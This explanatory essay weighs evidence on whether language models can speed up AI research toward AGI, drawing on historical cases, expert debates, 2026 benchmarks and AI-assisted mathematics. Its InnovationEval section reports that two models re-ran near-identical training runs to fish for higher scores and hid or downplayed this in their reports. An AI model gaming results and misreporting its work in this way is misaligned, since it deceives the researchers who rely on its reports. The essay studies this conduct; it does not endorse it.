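**The transformer** is the network design behind nearly all language models. Before 2017, the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on the words most relevant to the one it is about to produce. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. The new network could process all the words of a passage at once during training, so it made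 much better use of modern chips.

According to a footnote in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main components. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote new software, "massively accelerating our research". The work began with an insight that went against the usual practice of the time, but it took a lot of trial and error to turn it into something that worked, and better tools helped. Today a language model could do much of the work that Parmar, Kaiser and Gomez did.

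**Scaling** is the practice of making models better by training larger ones on more text. The idea that bigger networks do better was already familiar by 2020, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had measured regular improvements with more data in 2017. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along a smooth curve. When neither data nor computing power was the limit, a model with ten times as many adjustable numbers had a loss about 16 per cent lower. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

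People found these curves by running many experiments and corrected them by running more, without any single thinker having to struggle for years. The shortage seems to have been of people willing to spend large sums on the assumption that the curves would continue. Demski says he had not expected AI to progress through sheer size, and that this made him more doubtful that each advance needs a once-a-century insight. But the case gives little support to the idea that assistance from language models would speed up AGI, because computing power and money limited this work more than programming did, and a coding assistant supplies neither.

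**Reasoning models** are language models trained on problems with checkable answers, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The ideas behind them were public well before then. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is decades old. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early version of the training method.

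In January 2025, about four months after o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model. The recipe relied largely on simple rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek reported that it had also tried two more elaborate methods without success. If a second company could build such a model so soon, the advance can't have depended on an insight that only one person in a generation could have had. But DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible, and finding that out is often a large part of the difficulty.

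All three advances seem to fit Demski's picture better than Benson-Tilsen's. Each used ideas already in print and took a large number of experiments. But almost any idea looks like a small step once people know what came before it. The hard part may have been choosing which published ideas to take seriously, and a list of the ideas each advance used doesn't show how they were chosen.

The examples above are also all advances that led to today's language models. Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models are most of the way to AGI, so he could accept all of this and say that it concerns a different kind of progress. One of his own examples of a significant idea, universal computation, supports him better. In 1936, while working on a problem in mathematical logic, Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could carry out any computation. He did it by thinking, and faster experiments would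 not have helped, since there were no computers to run them on. Even this insight was not unique to one person, because Alonzo Church had solved the same problem by another route at about the same time.

The history therefore weakens his premise as a general claim about AI research, but it doesn't show whether the missing ideas are more like the transformer or universal computation.

### No help, or less help

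Someone who says that language models help only if the key ideas already exist may mean that, without those ideas, the models don't bring AGI closer at all. Or they may mean that the models bring it closer by less than their effect on everyday research would suggest. Benson-Tilsen's argument supports only this second, weaker claim. He tells Demski he agrees that automating the hard work can speed up the research leading to AGI. He doubts that it is likely to do so by a lot, meaning more than about a factor of two, but adds that he doesn't know.

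In the comments on the 2023 essay, he gives a calculation that shows where a limit of that size could come from. If a computer program spends half its running time on one task, speeding up that task alone can at most double the program's speed. The 60-day project had the same kind of limit, since even instant coding left 40 days of other work. In AI research, he says, the question is whether models help more and more with every part of the work, including the slow search for really new ideas.

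By the same arithmetic, if a share *s* of the time goes into finding ideas and models don't speed that up, progress can be at most 1/*s* times as fast as before.

| Share of the time spent finding ideas | Speedup if everything else is ten times faster | Speedup if everything else is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A limit of two means that half the time is spent on ideas. Benson-Tilsen doesn't derive his figure this way, and nobody knows the true share. Demski would presumably put the share much lower and add that quick experiments also shorten the search for ideas.

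The claim that models give no help at all needs much stronger assumptions. Suppose a key idea is missing, people need 30 more years to find it, and building a working system from it would then take another 10. Suppose also that language models don't help find the idea but make the building ten times faster. AGI then arrives in 31 years instead of 40, even though the idea did not exist when people started using the models. The models would give no help only if nobody ever found the idea or if building the system took almost no time. In the example above, though, the models make no difference to whether AGI arrives in the next five years.

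Benson-Tilsen applies a similar division of labour to biology in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (November 2026). He asks what would happen to the field if AI stopped improving in any basic way, though it might still become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable. He distinguishes tasks that such AI would speed up ten or a hundred times, or more, from those it would speed up "only a bit", such as conceptual understanding and the design of novel experiments. He asks for experts' opinions and doesn't present the division as settled. A hundredfold gain on some tasks is much more than skeptics usually allow, but the overall gain could still be small if the tasks that AI barely speeds up take enough of the time.

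Some evidence supports his remark about experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories and gave AI agents everything the scientists had at the time except their interpretation and decision. Each agent had to commit to a next step, which the testers scored against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the uncertainty is about seven or eight percentage points either way. The score measures agreement with one laboratory, and another good scientist might have chosen differently.

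Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and that a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the relevant knowledge. This fits the modest version of the reply better than the claim that models are no help. An agent that needs only a one-sentence hint can save an expert a great deal of work, if the expert knows what hint to give.

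## Whether language models can supply new ideas

The skeptics' reply depends on the premise that language models can carry out ideas but can't supply the ones AGI needs. In 2026, researchers tested whether models could invent AI methods, with mixed results. In mathematics, models solved famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The implications of these results for AGI depend partly on what counts as a new idea.

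### Three kinds of new idea

The least demanding kind of new idea is a recombination of known ones. Reasoning models, for example, combined reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, both of which had been published before OpenAI trained o1. A language model shows this ability if it produces a working combination that nobody had published. Confirming this takes a careful literature search, because a model trained on so much text may be repeating a paper that its users have forgotten.

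A model can also work out what known ideas imply, which means exploring the "deductive closure" that came up in the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski. The clearest evidence of this is a proof of a conjecture that many people have tried and failed to prove. Everyone had access to the axioms, so the failures show that the consequence was hard to see.

The most demanding kind of new idea is a new concept. Before 1936, mathematicians had only an informal notion of a calculation that follows fixed rules. Turing made the notion exact by describing an imaginary machine, and could then prove that no such calculation solves certain problems. People usually judge a concept by whether others adopt it and find other problems easier, which can take years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a quicker test for models, which is to train one only on what people knew in 1911 and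 see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In mathematics the last two kinds overlap, because mathematicians define new concepts in terms of older ones. In principle, a machine that only draws out consequences could reach any theorem without new concepts, but in practice it might never get there. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes 30 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A program would have 10³⁰ sequences to try, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion a second. A good concept combines several small steps into one. If it shortens the proof to six steps with 20 choices each, only 64 million sequences remain, and the same program could try them all in less than a tenth of a second. The ideas needed for AGI could likewise follow from what people already know and still be out of reach of anyone who lacks the right concept.

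### Asking models to match a human invention

Epoch AI, the group that interviewed AI researchers about their work, has built the most direct test of whether models can invent AI methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of this test, InnovationEval. Epoch took a recent paper by human researchers and asked models that had never seen it to invent something as good.

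The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary training on checkable answers, a model learns only whether each attempt was right. With SDPO, the model also receives feedback on what went wrong, uses it to work out what it should have written, and then learns to write that without the feedback.

Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing training method and tested whether they could improve on it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to do the whole project itself, from generating ideas to coding them, analysing the results and trying again until it succeeded or stopped.

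Neither model's method came close to SDPO. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods that it had access to. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded what Sol had gained by repeating runs, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

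Both models' reports made the work look better than it was. When they were making little progress, the models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a higher score. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score almost two points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left out its own. Both reports also described the new methods at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Anyone who wants ideas from these models would have to check whether each idea works and whether it is new.

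#### When the models knew the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding SDPO, although its report never mentioned the method. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but stopped after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the human authors' score.

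Giving the models the idea didn't close the gap, so part of the trouble was execution. This makes it hard to treat the 15 per cent as a measure of how inventive the models are. Fable 5.1 had an idea that was known to work and dropped it because the early experiments went badly. Sol or Fable 5 could have dropped a good idea of its own for the same reason.

The result is also a problem for the optimists, who expect people to supply the ideas and models to carry them out. Here the models had the idea and still did not carry it out successfully. But they were working alone, and a person who knew that SDPO works would have told Fable 5.1 to look for a bug.

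InnovationEval so far consists of one task based on one successful paper. Many other projects presumably failed and went unpublished, so a good human researcher with the same starting point and computing budget might not match SDPO either. SDPO is also closer to a combination of two known methods (reinforcement learning and training a model on its own outputs) than to a new concept, so matching it would not show that a model could supply a key idea for AGI. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test.

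### Where automated researchers beat people

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a much better result for models. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

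For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program measured how much of the problem the method had removed on each of three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean. If a method removes 90 per cent of the problem on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not score well by fixing only the easy part.

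The researchers did not allow agents to train the small model on a stronger model's answers. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents until the end.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, all of whom had written about at least one of the ten behaviours, contributed 30 ideas. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human ideas.

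The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas and could not improve them after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, with later attempts building on earlier ones. Luck does not fully explain that score, though, because the best methods also worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

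The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about equally good. All the agents had read the same human-written literature, so none were working without human ideas. But once they had read it, the study detected no further benefit from an experienced researcher's suggestion.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on familiar ones. Of their methods for the tendency to agree with users, 98 per cent used the same basic technique from earlier work. The human ideas were no more original, according to a language model that scored novelty. For two of the behaviours, the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When the researchers made the agents keep only methods that the model rated as novel, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In open-ended tests of the resulting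 models, the more novel method did much better on one behaviour and worse on the other.

#### Why the two studies came out differently

Both studies gave the agents a number to improve, so the existence of a score can't be the whole explanation.

| | InnovationEval | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A strong existing training method | Small models with plenty of room to improve |
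| Computing power | 3,000 GPU-hours for the whole project | About half a GPU-hour for each attempt |
| Published work | No internet access | A survey of the literature and web searches |
| Human work to beat | A finished, published method | Ideas that nobody had a chance to revise |

In the August study, an agent could learn within an hour that its idea was mediocre and try another. InnovationEval required better work, and agents could presumably run far fewer full tests. The human work also differed, because SDPO could be tested and revised before publication, while the 28 researchers could not run experiments and revise their ideas.

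In an earlier Anthropic study similar to the August one, nine agents tried to make a model trained without correct answers perform as well as one trained with them. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap. Again, the agents could use a score to check whether each idea worked.

### A paper that passed peer review

Chen and colleagues' agents had narrow assignments. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI and several universities that chooses its own hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers accepted one, which the team then withdrew as planned.

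People often cite this as the first fully AI-written paper to pass peer review, but the workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. If three ordinary papers each have a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 97 per cent, and on average about two do. One acceptance out of three is therefore weak evidence of even ordinary quality. The workshop was devoted to disappointing results, and the accepted paper reported that a proposed change to training had not helped. It was a competent small study, but its idea was not one that other researchers needed.

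Reviewers who read only the finished paper can miss problems in the work behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another study of agents that do whole research projects, concluded that an AI reviewer's scores could not be trusted alone. It also concluded that computing power did not limit the agents, which is consistent with what happened when Epoch gave models the answer.

### The mathematics of 2026

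Mathematics gives much stronger evidence that models can find what people have missed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies very tight limits on how irregularly the primes are spread. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a large table of numbers, although short sequences exist for the similar-looking determinant. The next day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

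These cases are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than people resolved between 1992 and 2025. Before that, the most resolved in a single year was four.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. The breadth of the results is evidence against an earlier suspicion that the problems posed by Paul Erdős were unusually suitable for AI. That suspicion was reasonable in August, when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős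 Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to his problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

#### Proofs and counterexamples

These results might seem less impressive if the models mostly find counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all numbers or shapes, and a fast computer can sometimes find one by trying many cases. Proving that a statement holds in every case usually takes more understanding.

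Counterexamples don't appear to be more common among AI results than among human ones. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, also about a fifth.

Finding a counterexample can also require ideas. In 2010, Francisco Santos disproved the original, stricter Hirsch conjecture with a 43-dimensional polyhedron that nobody could have found by trying shapes at random. He first identified a special kind of five-dimensional shape, then showed how to build the polyhedron from it.

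#### Whether the ideas were new

Mathematicians who recognised their own methods in OpenAI's papers are well placed to judge how new the ideas were. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from the days after the release. One is from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarked that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

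By the definitions above, this is recombination, but seeing that the trick applied took a good deal of insight. The same could be said of many good human papers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writing of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. He expects mathematicians to do many new things with these ideas once they understand them. An earlier case is GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one of Erdős's problems about sets in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs.

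The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows more of how a person and a model divided the work. It derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. To bound the number of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at each of them. A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, and a point where it is zero "*m* times over" counts as *m* of them. If this happens at *N* points, then *mN* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*. A large *m* therefore gives a tight bound. However, whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over.

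Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered Claude towards the corresponding case for whole numbers. After that, he says, Claude was far ahead of him. Its most startling suggestion concerned theta lifts, an existing tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could stand in for one more repetition of the zero, and Claude proposed using a chain of about √*x* lifts to study the primes up to *x*, or roughly a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

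*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists the other main tools, which number theorists also already knew. Judged by its parts, the proof combines known tools with a very long deduction. But using a chain whose length grows with the numbers under study is the kind of technique that mathematicians later name and use elsewhere. If they do, it will look more like a new concept.

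Human designers may need some time to find out why a language model's idea works. With the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, people knew that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. The original proof consists of 175,187 files in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checking programs accepted it. The guide for human readers on the same site had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still reduced the main step to thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

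The origins of the October ideas are even harder to trace. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so for the others mathematicians have little more than the finished argument.

#### What people contributed

Most of the October results needed less steering than Alpöge gave. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt, so nobody was suggesting approaches along the way.

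People did contribute the questions. In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures would be good ones. Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. Tao (2026) explains that such a resource can run out even though there are infinitely many possible questions, because some questions, such as what a very distant digit of pi is, have answers that would teach nobody anything.

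A good conjecture often contains part of the idea needed to prove it. It uses the right concepts, it is probably true, and it is hard for an interesting reason. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 such conjectures, and with them a great deal of human judgement. The proofs are still impressive, but they are better evidence about how well the model answers questions than about how well it finds them.

### From theorems to the design of a mind

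A researcher who asks a language model for a key idea for AGI can't state the problem as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers might agree that a mind has to form its own concepts, but they haven't agreed on what a machine would have to do to count as forming one. Working out that definition could be a large part of the missing idea, as defining computation was for Turing in 1936.

Without an exact question, it is also harder to benefit from a model that is usually wrong. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 per cent of the problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failure cost as much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is cheap for solutions to open problems, if someone can tell the successes from the failures. For the 42 per cent of results that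 came with a full Lean proof, Lean can verify the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed this four days after the release.

Suppose instead that a model writes 4,000 proposals for how a machine could form concepts, and that 372 of them are sound. An expert who reads them accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the rest. That leaves about 298 sound proposals and 726 unsound ones. The share of sound proposals has risen from 9 per cent to 29 per cent, but someone still has to build and test about a thousand systems to find out which proposals are sound. Models could do some of the reading, though so far they judge research proposals less well than experts do. They could also do much of the building, so the optimists' case for faster testing would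 matter even more if models supplied the ideas.

So far, models have tended to do better where feedback was easier to get and more reliable. They have done best at mathematics, where checking is easy and very reliable. They did well in Chen and colleagues' study, where feedback was easy to get but noisy, and poorly in InnovationEval, where it was noisy and hard to get. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

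There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on checkable answers works by variation and selection, as evolution does, and can therefore create new knowledge, contrary to the common view that models can only recombine what is in their training text. If that is right, the new knowledge depends on the test used to select answers. A model trained on proofs gets better at finding proofs, but the 2026 results do not settle whether it also gets better at finding theories of the mind.

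*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that where tests are poor, automated research into AI safety could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. This danger is smaller for research that aims only at capability because, as Demski argued, people can usually see whether an attempt worked. But with a new theory of the mind, that may take years, and a model that depends on frequent feedback would get very little of it in the meantime.

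The mathematics of 2026 makes it hard to defend the general claim that language models cannot have ideas. One can still argue that AGI needs new concepts in a field without exact questions, and that no model has yet supplied one there. But a model could help develop such a concept without supplying all of it. Alpöge brought an analogy and a sense of where to look, and Claude found a way to make the analogy work. A researcher with a partial theory of how minds form concepts might get similar help. However, Alpöge could use Lean to check whether the proof was finished, while this researcher would have to decide which of the model's suggestions were worth months of experiments.

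## Who chooses and tests the research directions

Some people think that AI companies already have far more ideas than they can use, and that progress depends on how well and how quickly the companies decide which ones to back. If so, an assistant that writes code or suggests more ideas may make little difference.

### Picking the right trick

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view in January 2025, in an online discussion about how to tell whether AGI was near. He divided AI research into routine programming, harder engineering, coming up with new ideas, and high-level decisions about which methods to pursue. For example, the ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model were already public when the company built it, but somebody still had to choose them from everything the company could have tried and commit a lot of money to them.

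In Ruthenis's model, senior researchers base these decisions on their own thinking and discussions, the results of large experiments, and a pool of ideas that nobody has yet tested at scale. Faster programming doesn't make them think faster, so it can help them only by returning results sooner or improving the pool. Ruthenis did not expect any model short of AGI to improve the pool, and he thought large experiments mostly wait for computers. He concluded that models might double what a company's researchers get done but would not multiply it by ten. This is a limit on the researcher speedup, so the progress speedup would be smaller.

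He cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had said that 95 per cent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. A company that picks the wrong method for a big training run can lose millions of dollars and a lot of computing time. A good idea also has to fit the rest of the training system. For example, one trick may need the network's internal numbers in one format, while another makes training much faster by keeping them in a different format. Someone then has to drop one of the tricks or find a clever way to combine them, and Ruthenis thought only senior researchers knew the whole system well enough to do that.

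He also pointed out that AI companies have plenty of money, so if a shortage of competent programmers were holding them back, he would expect them to have hired more already.

#### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had started the exchange. He had asked people to imagine AI that made a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster, and he estimated about a 20 per cent chance of this happening by January 2027.

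Greenblatt agreed that a lack of computing power might hold up progress however fast the researchers became, though he thought this somewhat unlikely. His claim was only about labour, and he believed most labour in AI research is engineering. People with relevant experience had told him that taste matters somewhat, but that many researchers have it and that fast execution is at least as important. AI companies also seemed to want good engineers about as much as they wanted research scientists.

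He replied to the point about hiring that no company can hire engineers who work ten times as fast, day and night, for almost nothing. Speed matters because some work is hard to divide. Ten programmers can't find one bug in a tenth of the time if each step of the search depends on the one before. Greenblatt added that engineers not only set up experiments but also make them use less computing power, the resource Ruthenis thought was scarce.

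Ruthenis had objected that the models would use some of that computing power. Greenblatt worked out the cost of running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with each writing 70 tokens (fragments of words) a second for a quarter of the time. Together they would write about 28 billion tokens a year. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost roughly $400,000, comparable to an employee's salary.

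Greenblatt and Ruthenis agreed that they differed on two questions. The first was whether larger versions of existing models could do most of the engineering at an AI company with little human help. The second was whether very cheap, fast engineering would greatly speed up the rest of the labour. Greenblatt seems closer to right on the first, given how much more code Anthropic's staff now merge. The second depends partly on whether models can help to choose ideas. Greenblatt expected them to be very fast engineers but only "ok" at directing experiments, and he thought even that would let people step in less often. Ruthenis said that if an AI could reliably pick the best ideas out of a large number, he would call it AGI.

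### Nine hundred times as much thinking

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company. Each copy had the employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour. Its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate, and it had extra computers to run the copies.

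The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how much sooner AI would reach a level that would otherwise take several years. The table converts their answers into speedups.

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
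| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

All these figures are far below 900, mainly because the researchers expected experiments to take too long to run. One said experiments were already queuing for computers. Another listed many parts of training that could be improved, including the network's design, the choice of data and the precision of the arithmetic, but said testing each change would still take computing power.

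Among the five, researcher 4 expected the speedup to shrink over time, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee thought that a new paradigm as important as the transformer would probably appear within three to ten years, and that so much extra labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

In this scenario the copies replace everyone, including the senior researchers, which goes well beyond assistance. If these estimates are right, models that only assist people, and whose judgement is no better than theirs, should speed up progress by less. But the interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional contacts, and thought they probably expected faster progress than most AI researchers did.

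A model with better judgement than the staff could do more than the copies, but the researchers disagreed about how much this would help. One said that near-ideal choices of experiments would not be "that much better than what competent researchers already do". Researchers 1 and 5 thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental work by 10 or 15 per cent. Researchers 3 and 4 expected the work to go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast.

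### Small experiments and large ones

Researchers who are short of computing power can run smaller experiments. The interviewees told Forethought that small experiments mostly take coding time, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Researcher 3 thought running experiments at the smallest useful scale would make experimental work ten times as fast, while researcher 1 put the gain at 5 per cent.

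Much of this disagreement is about whether small experiments predict large ones. One researcher pointed out that some techniques fail at small scale but work with more computing power. Training on people's judgements of answers, for example, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tested the technique only on small models could have dropped it.

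Suppose a company has 100 ideas a year, ten of which would improve its largest models. It tests all of them on small models. Eight of the ten good ideas pass, and so do 18 of the 90 bad ones. The company has just enough resources to test these 26 ideas at large scale, and it finds the eight good ones.

Now suppose language models let the company run 300 small tests a year, and it has plenty of further ideas of the same quality. If it tests 300 ideas once each, 78 pass. It still has room for only 26 large tests, so it has to pick a third of the 78. If it picks at random, it finds eight good ideas on average, the same as before.

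The company could do better by testing 200 ideas and then retesting the 52 that pass. If the errors in the small tests are due to chance, the second test removes most of the bad ideas. About 13 good ideas and seven bad ones remain, and the company can test all 20 at large scale, so it finds 13 good ideas a year instead of eight. But if the errors in the small tests come from the difference in scale, repeating them gives the same wrong results. All 52 ideas pass again, and the company still finds only eight good ideas a year.

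Tripling the number of small tests therefore yields either a gain of about 60 per cent or no gain. A researcher who can tell which of the 52 ideas will still work in a large model could do better in both cases.

### What better taste is worth

Suppose two researchers each have enough computing power for 40 experiments a year. One in 20 of Anna's experiments leads to an improvement, and one in 10 of Ben's does. On average, Anna finds two improvements a year and Ben finds four, so Anna would need twice as much computing power to match him. She has a 13 per cent chance of finding nothing all year, compared with about 1.5 per cent for Ben. If a language model writes both researchers' code instantly, they can still run only 40 experiments each, and Ben still finds twice as many improvements on average.

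Better taste can also save computing power within a single experiment. A researcher who sees early that a run won't produce anything useful can stop it and use the remaining computing time for something else. A researcher who can predict the result doesn't need to run the experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure research taste in *TasteVal*. They define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but their test covers only design and interpretation. Its eight tasks are on subjects such as choosing training data and adapting existing models. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports back, so the test-taker's programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt can use one GPU for up to 40 hours.

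Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours, they count its taste as twice the expert's.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' scores had doubled about every three months.

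The quality of the final result in the same attempts, regardless of how soon the model reached it, rose more slowly. It had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. This is probably because scores improve slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model whose final result is only slightly better than an expert's may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked how original the work was. A language model reviewed 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found none with a component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. However, none of the experts invented anything by this standard either, so the result may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours on one GPU more than the limits of models.

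This is fairly strong evidence against Ruthenis's expectation that only an AGI could make such choices well. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the experts did, and few people would call it an AGI in the strict sense. But Opus 5.5 was given the problem to work on, and Ruthenis was mostly concerned with decisions about which problem or method a whole company should pursue.

The study also did not let the experts use AI when designing experiments or interpreting results, so nobody knows how well an expert and Opus 5.5 would have done together. That combination matters most for judging how much models can assist human researchers.

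### Judging an idea before anyone tests it

In *TasteVal*, the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next one. Senior researchers often have to choose between proposals before anyone has run any experiments, and models have done much worse at this.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. A language model had written the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

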